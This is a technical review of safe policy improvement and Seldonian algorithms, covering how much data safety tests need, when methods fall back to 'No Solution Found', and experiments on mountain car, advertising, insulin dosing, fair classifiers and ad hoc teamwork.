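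In this model, the options' averages come from a bell curve, so near-ties are always possible. They would make the average number of samples infinite if the learner had to resolve every problem reliably, but the average is finite if it can abstain on the hardest fraction α of problems. For a fixed small error rate, the average is roughly proportional to 1/α when α is small, so halving the abstention rate roughly doubles the average number of samples.

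A learner with a fixed log needs more data than one that can stop early on easy problems and use the samples it saves on hard ones. The log must be large enough for the hardest problem the learner is expected to resolve. That size is proportional to 1/α², so halving the abstention rate α takes four times as much data.

Abstaining on individual people avoids much of this data requirement. Sawarni and colleagues give their learner the average reward of a random choice between the two treatments, plus a small bonus, whenever it abstains. Abstaining is then better than choosing when a person's treatment effect is close to zero. They proved that the resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy in its class shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, even if many effects are near zero. Without the bonus, the guarantee is only 1/√n. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes about twice as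 much data with the bonus and about four times as much without it. However, the faster rate counts the bonus as part of the policy's reward, so it applies only if abstaining is worth something to the user.

### Knowing that a better policy exists without finding it

One can learn from a log that treatment helps some types without learning which ones. If treatment helped no type, each type's estimated effect would be positive with probability at most one half. So if clearly more than half of the estimates are positive, that is evidence that treatment helps at least one type, even with a single outcome per type and treatment.

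Suppose treatment helps 10,000 out of a million types by some amount and harms the rest by the same amount. The noise in the estimated effect is as large as the effect for the types that benefit, and 1,000 times as large for the others. With one outcome per type and treatment, about 8,400 of the types that benefit have positive estimates. So do about 494,600 of the others, almost exactly half.

The total is about 503,000. If treatment helped nobody, the expected total would be at most 500,000, with a standard deviation of about 500. The total is about six standard deviations above 500,000, so treatment almost certainly helps some types.

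Bastani and colleagues introduce their result with a similar example but leave out the difference in noise, and the argument fails without it. If every type's noise were as large as its effect, most of the types that treatment harms would have negative estimates, and only about 165,000 estimates would be positive. Their formal theorem includes the difference and adds a few dozen types for which the log measures the harm very precisely, to show that treating everyone is not the best policy either. Their test weights each positive estimate by the square of its size relative to its noise, instead of just counting them.

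Finding an improving policy is harder. In the example, ranking types by estimated effect divided by noise and treating those above a cutoff of 3 or 4 would do more harm than good. A cutoff of 3 selects about 230 types that benefit from treatment and about 1,330 that are harmed by it. A cutoff of 4 selects about 13 that benefit and about 31 that are harmed.

The proof applies to algorithms that follow such a ranking, which Bastani and colleagues call monotone. Whenever a monotone algorithm treats one type, it also treats every type with a higher ratio. They divide the types into groups, each with one type that benefits and many that do not. With few data, each type that does not benefit has at least an 18% chance of outranking the one that does, so in a large group at least one almost certainly will. A monotone algorithm that treats the type that benefits must then also treat the type ranked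 above it, and the harm cancels the benefit.

In the theorem, the existence test needs only one outcome per type and treatment, while every valid monotone algorithm needs a number that grows with k, though more slowly than the sixteenth root of k. The proof requires about 10¹⁸ types even under the most favorable settings, so it does not establish a gap for a study with a few dozen patient groups.

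The gap also depends on the monotonicity condition. Bastani and colleagues consider the condition natural because a higher ratio is stronger evidence of benefit for a single type. But their algorithms know each type's noise level, and in the example all the types that benefit have the same noise level. An algorithm could therefore test those 10,000 types as a group. With one outcome per type and treatment, the standard error of their average effect would be one hundredth of the effect, which is small enough to show that treating the whole group is an improvement. A monotone algorithm cannot return this policy, because the policy leaves many higher-ranked types untreated. Bastani and colleagues call their result a partial gap, and it is an open question whether any gap remains for unrestricted algorithms.

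### Two meanings of "No Solution Found"

If NSF means that the log is too small, the user should collect more data, but if it means that no acceptable policy exists, the user should change the constraint or keep the existing policy. Weber and colleagues, for example, use NSF in both senses.

A fallback can mean that no suitable policy exists or that more data is needed, and the two are easy to confuse. A NeurIPS reviewer praised RobinHood for "suggesting that no solution exists and more data needs to be collected", and also asked whether the method could tell users when no suitable policy exists.

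A user can tell the two apart because they have separate symbols, "??" and "0". Bastani and colleagues suggest that such answers could help a user decide whether to collect a larger dataset, record more about each person, run a randomized trial or give up on a data-driven policy.

Returning "0" takes more data than finding an improving policy. If treatment harms all ten types by 0.2, the algorithm can return "0" only once it has determined the direction of all ten effects. This takes about 910 outcomes per type and treatment, compared with 650 to find an improving policy when one type benefited. If one effect is exactly zero and the other nine are harmful, no improving policy exists, but no valid algorithm can reliably confirm this, because even a tiny benefit for that one type would make an improving policy possible.

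For the same reason, a method like HCPI cannot show that no policy beats the baseline, but it could rule out gains above a chosen size. It would compute an upper confidence bound on every policy's gain and, if all the bounds were below that size, report that no policy gains that much. Unlike a search for a policy that passes, this test does not need a smaller δ when there are more policies, because the report is wrong only if some policy does gain that much and its bound is too low. For any one such policy, that happens with probability at most δ. But policies very different from the old one have little relevant data, so their upper bounds stay high.

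An ordinary NSF can also be informative if the user knows how often to expect one. In the running example with the normal test and 100 trajectories, a candidate with a gain of 0.05 fails almost as often as one with no gain (77% compared with 95%), so NSF is weak evidence about which of the two the method tested. With 2,000 trajectories, the better candidate fails only about 1% of the time, so NSF is strong evidence that the candidate's gain was below 0.05. It is weaker evidence about other policies, because the search may have missed a better one.

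## The first experiments: gridworld, mountain car and advertising data

The paper that introduced HCPI gave the first measurements of how much data a safety test needs. Thomas and colleagues ran the method on two standard test problems and a simulated advertising system. Thomas repeated the experiments in the dissertation later that year, with lower-variance estimators and, for advertising, much larger datasets. Both works plot the average performance of the policy in use after HCPI has run, counting each fallback at the baseline's performance. Neither plots the fallback rate, but some of the results determine or bound it.

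### Three tasks and one design

In the gridworld task, an agent crosses a 4×4 board from one corner to the opposite one and loses a point for every move. Each run lasts at most ten moves. With the hand-made baseline policy, the agent almost always arrives in time but takes more moves than necessary, and the policy scores only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the mountain car task, the car starts at the bottom of a valley and must first reverse up the hill behind it to gain speed for the hill in front. The policy chooses between forward, reverse and no acceleration. Each choice lasts 20 time steps, which keeps the trajectories short. The best policies reach the top after five choices.

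In the advertising task, HCPI learned from visitors generated by a simulator. Researchers at the software company Adobe trained the simulator on records from a large company's website. On each visit, the policy picks one of two classes of advertisement. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

The trajectories in all three tasks come from simulators, so Thomas and colleagues could measure performance almost exactly, using at least 10,000 new runs for each point on their learning curves.

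Every experiment used a δ of 0.05, used one fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate policy, and set the required level to an estimate of the baseline's performance. That estimate would be noisy for someone who has only a log. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 baseline returns has a standard error of 0.05, which is as large as the gain in the running example. An estimate that is too high causes extra fallbacks. If it is too low, a policy slightly worse than the baseline can pass, which is not an error under the guarantee.

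### Mountain car with a fixed log

Thomas and colleagues ran the basic version of HCPI on mountain car logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, with 100 trials at each size. With 50 trajectories and the concentration inequality, HCPI kept the baseline in all 100 trials, so we can be 95% confident that the true fallback rate was above 97%. With 900 trajectories and the same inequality, HCPI improved the policy, and with 5,000 it found an optimal policy using any of the three bounds. The t-test needed less data than the concentration inequality, and the bootstrap needed the least.

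The formula for the capped bound explains the result at 50 trajectories. The test set contains 40, and HCPI uses two of those to choose the cap on the weighted returns. With the remaining 38, the last term of the bound subtracts 0.23 times the cap from the average. A cap of 10 would subtract 2.3, although no policy can score above 1. The lowest cap HCPI allows is 1, which reduces the subtraction to 0.23 but removes most of what the large weights contribute to the average. With 900 trajectories, a cap of 10 subtracts only about 0.13.

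Thomas reports that HCPI returned a policy in every mountain car trial with 5,000 trajectories. The exact version's fallback rate fell from nearly 100% at 50 trajectories to nearly zero at 5,000, although the two figures come from slightly different estimators. Neither work shows how many trajectories it took for the rate to fall below 50%.

For the t-test and the bootstrap, the average returns give a rough upper limit on the fallback rate. With 200 trajectories, both versions had an average return of about 0.6. Suppose the baseline scores about 0.2, which is where the scale of the mountain car learning curves begins. Since no policy scores above 1, at most about half the trials could then have fallen back to the baseline. The fallback rate could also have been zero, because the average would be the same if every trial had returned a new policy that scores 0.6.

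The dissertation's gridworld results are similar. With 50 trajectories, only the version that combined the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy in any trial. With 700, every version produced improvements.

An older method, conservative policy iteration, avoids fallbacks by fixing the amount of data in advance. If the current policy is far enough from the best one, the method replaces it with a better policy with high probability. But on the gridworld it needed more than the 1,400 trajectories covered by the learning curves to make its first change, and HCPI had nearly reached the best policy by the end of those curves. Thomas notes that the comparison is unfair because the safety analysis of conservative policy iteration was meant as theory, and its sample sizes were not intended for practical use.

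HCPI does not guarantee a change, however bad the baseline is. Thomas renamed the method from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement" in the dissertation because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement was likely.

### Keeping the candidate close to the baseline

On mountain car, the exact version needed 900 trajectories without cross-validation and 400 with it. Cross-validation tunes how far the candidate may move from the baseline. The search considers only mixtures of the baseline and another policy, which in each situation give the other policy's action probabilities weight α (alpha) and the baseline's weight 1 − α.

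To choose α, HCPI divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For each value of α, it leaves out one part, uses the others to find the best mixture, and scores that mixture on the part it left out. It repeats this for every part and averages the scores. To score a mixture, HCPI uses the left-out data to predict whether it will pass the safety test. If so, the score is the mixture's estimated performance, and if not, it is the mixture's predicted lower bound. A policy that only fits noise in one set of trajectories will usually do badly on another, so values of α that permit overfitting get low scores. HCPI then uses the best α to search for a mixture on the whole training set.

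The restriction also limits the importance weights, much as the step size does in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*.

Cross-validation helps most when the data are scarce or the bound is cautious. In the dissertation's gridworld trials, it greatly improved the results of the concentration inequality, but with the bootstrap and 700 trajectories it made the average slightly worse. Overfitting was no longer a problem with that much data, and Thomas suggests that the restriction sometimes excluded good policies for no benefit.

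### Collecting new data after each improvement

A user who can keep collecting data does not have to rely on a single log from the baseline. Thomas and colleagues built an incremental version of HCPI, called Daedalus, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy that looks best among the baseline and the policies that have passed a safety test so far.
2. Add one fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set.
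3. Search for a candidate and test it.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than all the earlier policies, add it to the list.

A fallback matters less when the method can collect another batch of trajectories and try again. On mountain car, where each batch had 50 trajectories, the t-test and bootstrap versions without cross-validation reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86 after 200 trajectories. The same bounds gave about 0.6 when applied once to a fixed log of 200 trajectories.

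The improvement comes from data collected with the new policy. Its trajectories resemble those of still better policies more closely than the baseline's did, so the importance weights vary less.

In the earlier ten-step example, a normal test needed about 38,000 trajectories to pass the candidate half the time. Suppose the method first tests an intermediate policy, which takes the preferred action with probability 0.75 instead of 0.9 and has half the gain. That policy needs about 9,000 test trajectories to pass half the time. With data from the intermediate policy, the original candidate then needs only about 570 more. Together, the two steps take about a quarter of the data needed for the single large step.

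In mountain car, better policies also produce shorter trajectories. In a separate comparison of bounds on this task, Thomas used a decent policy that took 28 decisions on average to reach the top and a much better one that took 7. If every decision multiplied the second moment of the weight by 1.64, as in the ten-step example, the second moment would be about 32 after 7 decisions and about a million after 28.

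The published curves come from Daedalus2, a variant of Daedalus with a weaker guarantee. Daedalus empties its test set whenever it accepts a policy, so the next safety test starts with few trajectories. Daedalus2 keeps all of them. But earlier tests determine which policy collects later training data, and those data influence later candidates, so a candidate is no longer fully independent of the trajectories used to test it. Thomas expects the resulting bias to be small because each test reveals only whether the candidate passed. With the concentration inequality, the guarantee remains exact until the first change of policy, so the amount of data needed for a first improvement is unaffected.

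Repeated testing also raises the probability of an error somewhere in the run. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ, capped at 1. The mountain car curves cover 900 trajectories in 18 batches of 50, with one round per batch. At a δ of 0.05, the corrected limit for the whole run is 90%, compared with 10% under the original formula. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or about 60%. Thomas leaves open whether this smaller limit applies, because the rounds share training data.

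A user could restore an overall limit of 5% by dividing δ among the 18 rounds, but this would raise the multiplier z in the normal test from 1.645 to about 2.77 and cause more fallbacks. For the fixed candidate with a gain of 0.05 and a log of 1,000 trajectories, the fallback rate would rise from 12% to about 48%.

### Advertising

The advertising curves in the 2015 paper cover 3,000 trajectories, each one visitor's history, and average only ten trials. The approximate bounds again improved the policy sooner than the concentration inequality did. Ten trials are too few to estimate a fallback rate. If five of the ten had found a solution, the true solution rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

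The dissertation extends the curves to 100,000 visitors and tests a new candidate after every 25,000, which is roughly a week of data for a small company. Thomas reports improvements from as few as 1,000 visitors with the approximate version, although the smallest fixed log in the chart has 10,000. These results are averages over only ten trials because the computations were slow.

Clicks are so rare that most trajectories contain little information. In the dissertation's simulator, a policy that picks between the two classes at random gets a click on 0.27% of visits. A trajectory has ten visits, so about 97% of visitors never click. A log of 3,000 visitors would contain about 80 who do, and the candidate search would use about 16 of them.

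In one example, the dissertation applies the exact bound to a single fixed candidate. The baseline had a click rate of 0.432%, and the new policy had a true rate of 0.496%, measured on two million simulated visitors. From a log of 100,000 visitors, nine tenths of them served by the baseline and the rest by the random policy, the concentration inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447%. The new policy would have passed the safety test, but the bound confirmed only about a quarter of its true gain. A policy with a much smaller gain would probably have failed even with this much data.

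Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, applied the same three bounds to real logs from two banks. They evaluated new policies only on visitors whom the banks had assigned to a random strategy, which left about 20,000 of 200,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 of 4 million at the second. They then split these into a validation set and a test set. A company with millions of recorded visits may therefore be able to use only a small fraction of them for a safety test.

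The advertising data were easier to reweight in one respect. Only about 5% of visits came from returning customers, so most trajectories had a single decision and a single importance ratio. But that ratio can be larger when there are more offers to choose from. It can be as high as 7 if a random strategy shows each of seven offers equally often.

### Errors far below the allowed 5%

Thomas and colleagues found no errors in the gridworld and advertising experiments. In mountain car, the error rate was below 0.6% for every version. These rates were all well below the 5% that the user had allowed.

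The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. Finding no errors in 100 gridworld runs implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of runs contain one. Finding none in ten advertising runs allows, at the same confidence, a rate as high as 26%. The 0.6% error rate for mountain car must be per safety test, not per run, because a single error in 100 runs would already be 1%. With 18 tests per run, that rate could still mean that as many as one run in ten accepts a bad policy.

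The error rate is below the allowed rate partly because the bounds are cautious. The concentration inequality subtracts 2.72 standard errors, which would produce errors only 0.3% of the time for a normally distributed average, and then subtracts a further amount to account for the range.

HCPI with the bootstrap probably made almost no errors because most of its candidates were better than the baseline, and accepting a better policy is never an error. This is especially true of Daedalus2, where the required level stays at the original baseline's performance while the candidates keep improving. Caution cannot explain the low error rate. When Thomas repeated the earlier test on a skewed distribution, with a million trials at each sample size and starting from only five samples, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. A user whose baseline is already close to the best possible policy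 would have more bad candidates, and should expect an error rate nearer to 5% with the bootstrap.

Another source of caution in the dissertation's approximate version is its use of a form of weighted importance sampling, which in small samples pulls a candidate's estimated performance toward that of the policy that collected the data. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the logged return.

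This bias makes the estimate too high for a candidate worse than the baseline. In Thomas's gridworld tests with few trajectories, the lower bound for such candidates exceeded their true performance much more than 5% of the time. The bound exceeded the baseline's performance far less often, so most of these candidates would still have failed the safety test. The same bias makes the estimate too low for a candidate better than the baseline, which causes more fallbacks. In the advertising example, the new policy's click rate was estimated at 0.484% instead of 0.496%.

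These experiments did not compare HCPI with a learner that has no safety test, so they do not show how much extra data the test requires. Sawarni and colleagues later compared the exact and t-test versions of HCPI with other methods on one-decision problems.

### A later use in automated driving

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, used the bootstrap version to train a simulated car. The scenarios included a truck suddenly cutting in front of the car and the vehicle ahead braking hard. In each round, the car drives 39 trajectories with the current policy, 13 for training and 26 for testing. It adopts the new policy only if the lower bound on that policy's performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. Otherwise it keeps the current policy and adds another 39 trajectories to the same data in the next round.

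This test is harder than the one in Daedalus because each accepted policy becomes the new baseline, which raises the level the next policy must reach. The method also discards its data after each acceptance, so the next safety test starts with only 26 trajectories. However, the training rule discourages the new policy from changing any action's probability by more than about 20% at a time, which keeps the importance weights moderate.

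The study compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%. At higher levels, the method changed the car's policy less often and needed more data for each change, but the car's performance was steadier. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the method kept the current policy, so their results confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. The power formula suggests that the effect could be large. For a fixed candidate and a known required performance level, an even chance of passing takes about six times as many test trajectories at 90% confidence as at 70%.

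At the default level of 90%, the final policy's return was higher than that of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning method without a safety test, by 44.7% in the truck scenario and 108.2% in the braking scenario. PPO's performance rose and fell during training, while that of the tested policies rose steadily. In a simulator, a fallback only adds computing time, so the final result can still be good even if fallbacks are frequent.

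The safety test does not guarantee that each new policy is better than the last, although Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. At 90% confidence, each test may accept a worse policy up to 10% of the time, so after ten rounds the kδ limit on the chance of accepting at least one worse policy reaches 100%.

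## Experiments that measure the solution rate directly

The HCPI experiments plotted average performance, which only puts bounds on the fallback rate. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues plotted the solution rate itself by running their algorithms hundreds of times at each dataset size and counting the runs that returned a solution.

### Insulin dosing

The main insulin experiment used one simulated adult, a δ of 0.05 and 200 runs for each amount of data. The algorithm first returned new policies with about one month of data, did so frequently from about 75 days, and did so in every run with about 180 days. With 200 successes in 200 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true solution rate with about 180 days of data was above 98%. None of the returned policies made low blood sugar more common.

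During the first weeks, the patient stays on the physician's policy. Under that policy, blood sugar is at or below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycemia, for about 1% of the day, or 15 minutes.

The first month yields little because only about a quarter of the logged days, seven or eight out of 30, count toward any one candidate. With eight days and δ divided among 28 bounds, the t-test puts the lower bound about 4.3 standard errors below the estimate. After 180 days, about 45 days count and the gap falls to 3.1 standard errors. The standard error is smaller too, so the margin is less than a third as wide. The test also allows for uncertainty about the baseline by requiring the candidate's lower bound to reach an upper bound for the physician's policy, not just an estimate.

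Some candidates probably pass this early because they cause very few lows. The penalty for lows is zero on a day without any, so if a candidate's penalty averages close to zero, it also varies little from day to day.

Thomas and colleagues used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise in the algorithm's estimates. The model was a second simulated person, whose response to insulin was similar but not identical, and it predicted part of the day-to-day variation so that they could remove it. Choosing the settings with the model alone would have been unsafe, because the settings that were best for the model caused frequent low blood sugar in the patient. Without the model, the algorithm's results were similar but slightly weaker.

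For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran a learner with the same 27 candidates but no safety test. It always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made lows more common. From about 75 days of data, at least 95% of its policies did not. The algorithm with the safety test began to return solutions frequently at about the same point, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that the safety guarantee has little downside here. That is fair for this patient, but between 75 and 180 days the algorithm still sometimes kept the old policy when the learner without the test would very probably have chosen a safe one. A physician with a single log also has no simulator to check whether 75 days is enough.

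The solution rate changed with the constraint. In further experiments with 32 runs each, Thomas and colleagues first limited the fraction of time spent below 70 mg/dL, rather than a penalty that grows with severity. The algorithm then needed more data, probably because the new measure ignores mild lows, so each day provides less information.

They then required that *high* blood sugar not become more common. The algorithm returned NSF in every run, even with a year of data. A check of all 27 candidates showed that each would either break this constraint or lower the expected return, so more data would not have helped.

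When the physician's initial range was much worse, with a CR between 20 and 30, the algorithm found improvements with little data. This fits the power formula, since a poor baseline leaves room for a larger gain.

### Job applicants and student grades

The same study tested prediction algorithms, for which records are much easier to collect than days of patient data. In one task, a linear model predicted the aptitude of synthetic job applicants, on a scale from −3 to 3, from their résumé scores. The model's average prediction error for one group of applicants had to be within 0.1 of its average error for the other. The algorithms put 80% of the records into the safety test, δ was 0.05, and each point on the curves was an average of 200 runs.

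The version that used the t-test needed about 10,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the version that used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000.

Hoeffding's margin accounts for this 30-fold difference. The test pairs an applicant from one group with an applicant from the other and subtracts one prediction error from the other. If predictions also lie between −3 and 3, these differences can be anywhere from −12 to 12, a range of 24. The constraint has two sides, so each bound uses half of δ. The margin is then

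24 × √(ln 40 / (2 × number of pairs)),

which stays above 0.1 until there are about 106,000 pairs. With groups of equal size, that takes a log of about 266,000 applicants. Below that size even a perfectly fair model would usually fail, because the margin alone uses up the whole tolerance.

The Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the constraint, and the t-test version did so in fewer than 5% of runs. A standard alternative, which adds a penalty for unfairness to the learning objective, always returned a model. With little data, that model often discriminated too much, even when the penalty was strong enough to make the average unfairness about right.

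Thomas and colleagues also used real records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university to predict grade point averages (GPAs) from nine entrance exams. The requirement was that average prediction errors for men and women differ by at most 0.05 points. Ordinary regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's GPAs relative to women's by about 0.27 points. The t-test version kept the difference to about 0.03 points.

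The algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 trials, but the trials used nearly the same data. Each left out one student and trained on everyone else, so any two training sets differed by a single student. In effect, the experiment measured whether the algorithm finds a solution on one large dataset. Its success is unsurprising because the test's margin is only about 0.017, a third of the tolerance, if prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and there are equal numbers of men and women.

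A second experiment on the same students varied the dataset size. The task was to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0, under one of five definitions of fairness. For each size, the researchers drew 250 random training sets and tested the resulting models on other students. The Seldonian algorithms kept their error rates below 5% for every definition. Standard classifiers were usually unfair at every size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness, always returned a model, but it was often unfair when the training set was small.

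Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off was a low solution rate in some cases. The definition of fairness affects how much data the test can use. For example, "equal opportunity" compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts low grades for men and for women, so only students with high grades count. If half the students have high grades, the test can use only half of the test set.

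Some definitions also need a looser bound. The "80% rule" requires that the rate of positive predictions for one group be at least 80% of the rate for the other. There is no unbiased estimate of this ratio, so the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines the worst ends. Both rates are unlikely to be at their worst ends at once, so the result is more cautious than δ requires. For a simple difference between two equally noisy rates, this makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide, which doubles the data needed. Thomas and colleagues suggest replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound to raise the solution rate.

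### A solution rate that stops at 80%

More data does not always raise the solution rate to 100%, even when acceptable solutions exist. The *Plotting* page of UMass Amherst's tutorial on Seldonian algorithms shows this with a simple regression problem. The algorithm must minimize mean squared error while keeping it between 1.25 and 2.0. The lower limit is artificial, since people don't normally limit how accurate a model can be, but it makes the objective conflict with a constraint. δ is 0.1 for each limit.

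The tutorial ran 1,000 trials at each of twelve dataset sizes, from 32 to 65,536 records. Least squares regression always returned a model, but it often broke the lower limit. The Seldonian algorithm returned no model at the smallest sizes. As the datasets grew, its solution rate rose to about 80% and stayed there.

The early fallbacks come from the width of the allowed range. When the search predicts whether a candidate will pass the test, it doubles the test's margin, and this doubled margin must fit inside the range on both sides of the candidate's error. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a candidate whose error is in the middle of the range needs about 250 test records before the search predicts it will pass.

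The objective causes the later fallbacks. As the margins shrink, the search can choose models with lower errors, and in the UMass Amherst experiments the returned solutions drifted from the middle of the range toward 1.25. This is the edge effect from the power calculations, in which more data bring the candidate closer to the limit instead of making it more likely to pass.

The same calculation predicts the height of the plateau. At a δ of 0.1, a candidate chosen with a doubled margin would pass 90% of the time if its estimated error on the training data were exactly right. Noise in that estimate lowers the probability to 72% if one fifth of the data go to the search, 79% with two fifths and 82% with half. The observed 80% is close to the last two figures.

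UMass Amherst leaves open whether this algorithm is consistent, meaning that its solution rate would eventually reach 100%. If the explanation above is right, the rate would not reach 100% in this problem. A small change used in the algorithm of Weber and colleagues would fix that. Their search accepts a candidate only if the predicted bound clears the limit by a small fixed amount, which removes the edge effect once there are enough data.

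The insulin algorithm had no plateau because it tested all 27 candidates, rather than just one, and could return any that passed. The list was also fixed, so the safe candidates did not move closer to the limit as the log grew.

The doubled margin does keep the error rate low. In the regression problem, the error rate never rose above 0.5%, though the user had allowed 10%.

### Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates

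*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) measured solution rates for problems with many decisions per trajectory. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never trained with, such as a warehouse robot sharing the floor with robots from other manufacturers. The algorithm has a log of past episodes and a short list of candidate policies. It tests every candidate on the log, dividing δ among them, and selects the passing candidate with the highest estimated return.

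They used three games:

- In Chain World, three agents must all choose "forward" to advance along a chain of ten states toward a large reward. If they all choose "back", they return to the start and get a small reward. If they disagree, nobody moves.
- In a two-player version of Blackjack, both players must agree to draw a card or to stop. Otherwise the turn passes.
- In Level-Based Foraging, two players walk around a grid and collect food, some of which takes both of them to pick up.

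| | Chain World | Blackjack | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Enough agreement | Enough agreement | High enough return |
| Length of an episode | 200 steps | Up to 10 turns | 25 steps |
| Episodes in the log | 20 to 2,000 | 10 to 10,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| δ | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logging policies | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs at each size | 60 | 80 | 30 |

In Chain World, the t-test version returned a policy in about 25% of runs with only 20 episodes, and the rate rose with more data. None of the policies it returned broke the requirement. A learner with no safety test always returned a policy, and 10% to 25% of those policies were unreliable, depending on the size of the log.

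The comparison at 20 episodes provides limited evidence because a 25% solution rate in 60 runs yields only about 15 policies. None of them was bad, but at 95% confidence the true share of bad policies could still be as high as 18%, which is within the range for the untested learner.

In Blackjack, only one of the four candidates met the requirement, and the algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes before it returned policies regularly. With very small logs, the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy. The empirical Bernstein version never did, but it returned policies less often. The untested learner often chose an unreliable policy, because the best policy for winning is not always the best for agreement.

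In Foraging, the solution rate with 10,000 episodes was about 75% using the t-test and slightly lower using the Bernstein bound. The requirement was a minimum return, and the untested learner already maximizes return. That learner stopped making errors once it had about 5,000 episodes, which is also when the tested algorithm began to return policies consistently, so by then the test was no longer preventing mistakes. A test is more useful when the requirement concerns something other than reward, because an untested learner can then keep choosing unacceptable policies no matter how much data it has.

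### A better estimator

These solution rates depend on how the algorithm estimates a candidate's performance. Zorzi and colleagues also ran it with per-decision importance sampling, which uses only the log and the importance weights. They tested ten logging policies with two bounds each, and the algorithm returned a policy in only one of the 20 combinations (Chain World with the t-test). In the other 19, the fallback rate was 100% at every dataset size.

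Chain World's episodes last 200 steps. Even if the candidate and the logging policy were so similar that each decision multiplied the second moment of the weight by only 1.1, the second moment would be about 190 million by the last step.

The doubly robust estimator replaces most of this weighting with a prediction. It first builds a model of the game from part of the log and uses the model to predict how well the candidate would do. It then corrects the prediction with the rest of the log, using importance weights only on the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. For a single decision, the estimate is

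predicted value of the candidate + weight × (observed reward − predicted reward).

If rewards are around 0.5 and the predictions are typically off by 0.05, the weights multiply numbers a tenth as large. When large weights cause most of the noise, this cuts the standard error about tenfold and the number of trajectories needed about a hundredfold. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the logging policy's probabilities are known. The approximate patient in the insulin study served the same purpose.

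Part of the improvement comes from giving the algorithm a list of policies that the teammates might be following, which in these experiments always included the true ones. The algorithm picks the policy that best fits the log and builds it into the model. Importance sampling doesn't use this list. The method also computes the candidate's value in every state, which was feasible with the 8,192 combinations of state and action in Blackjack and about 31,000 in Foraging. When Zorzi and colleagues tried neural networks and other approximations that could handle larger problems, the results were poor.

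Like the t-test's, the Bernstein version's 5% or 15% limit on errors is only approximate. The bound requires estimates that cannot be negative, so the method adds a constant to each one. The proof that this constant is large enough assumes that importance weights never exceed 1. But they exceed 1 whenever the candidate favors an action more than the logging policy did, and a large weight can then push an estimate below zero despite the constant. Even so, no errors occurred with this bound in the experiments.

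### Randomness in the logging policy

The solution rate differed greatly between logs, which the averages above do not show. In Blackjack and Foraging, each logging policy chose a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise followed a trained neural network. Zorzi and colleagues found that when ε was below 0.3, the solution rate was very low and sometimes zero, even with the largest logs. With more random policies, it rose as high as 100%. Foraging's 75% is an average over three logging policies with different amounts of randomness, so it does not predict the rate for any particular log.

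The importance weights explain much of this. Suppose there are two actions, and the candidate takes one with probability 0.95, while the logging policy usually takes the other. If ε is 0.1, the logging policy takes the candidate's preferred action only 5% of the time, and the second moment of the weight for that decision is about 18. If ε is 0.5, those figures are 25% and about 3.6. Over four such decisions the weights are multiplied together, and the second moment of the product is about 106,000 when ε is 0.1 and 170 when ε is 0.5.

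Random actions do no harm in a simulated card game, but in a hospital or a warehouse, acting at random 30% of the time may be worse than keeping the existing policy. Real logs are therefore likely to resemble the ones on which the algorithm rarely returned a new policy.

### Classifiers with later consequences

When a trajectory has only one decision, the weights stay moderate and the solution rate rises much sooner. Weber and colleagues tested their algorithm, THEIA, on two such problems. In one, a classifier predicts whether a young person leaving foster care in the United States will find a full-time job, and the prediction influences how much financial aid they get. In the other, a bank predicts which of 250,000 loan applicants will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The personal records are real, but the researchers simulated the later effects on each person's finances.

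A new classifier had to leave each of two groups no worse off than the existing classifier did. The groups were defined by race in the first problem and by age in the second, and δ was 0.1 for each group. Meeting both requirements is harder than meeting one, because a candidate that passes each of two independent tests 90% of the time passes both only 81% of the time.

In 500 trials at each dataset size, THEIA first returned solutions for foster care with between 1.5% and 3.1% of the available data (Weber and colleagues give both figures). With 12.5% of the data, it returned a solution in 90% of trials. For the loans, it first returned solutions with 0.1% of the data, and it returned one in every trial with 0.4%. If the full dataset is the 250,000 clients, those percentages are about 250 and 1,000 people. No returned classifier broke either constraint.

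The standard methods, including Fairlearn and logistic regression, nearly always returned a classifier, but never one that satisfied both constraints. An older Seldonian algorithm often found solutions with less data than THEIA needed. This wasn't an advantage, because the older algorithm tested for ordinary fairness, such as equal rates of positive predictions, and its classifiers also failed the constraints on consequences.

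THEIA needed more data when the predictions affected people's lives less strongly. In the foster care simulation, a person's outcome is a weighted sum of the prediction and random noise, and the results above use a weight of 0.9 for the prediction. At lower weights THEIA returned solutions less often, although with enough data it still found some at every weight above zero. The power formula suggests that reducing the weight from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the effect of a better classifier nine times smaller, so detecting it takes 81 times as much data even if the noise stays the same.

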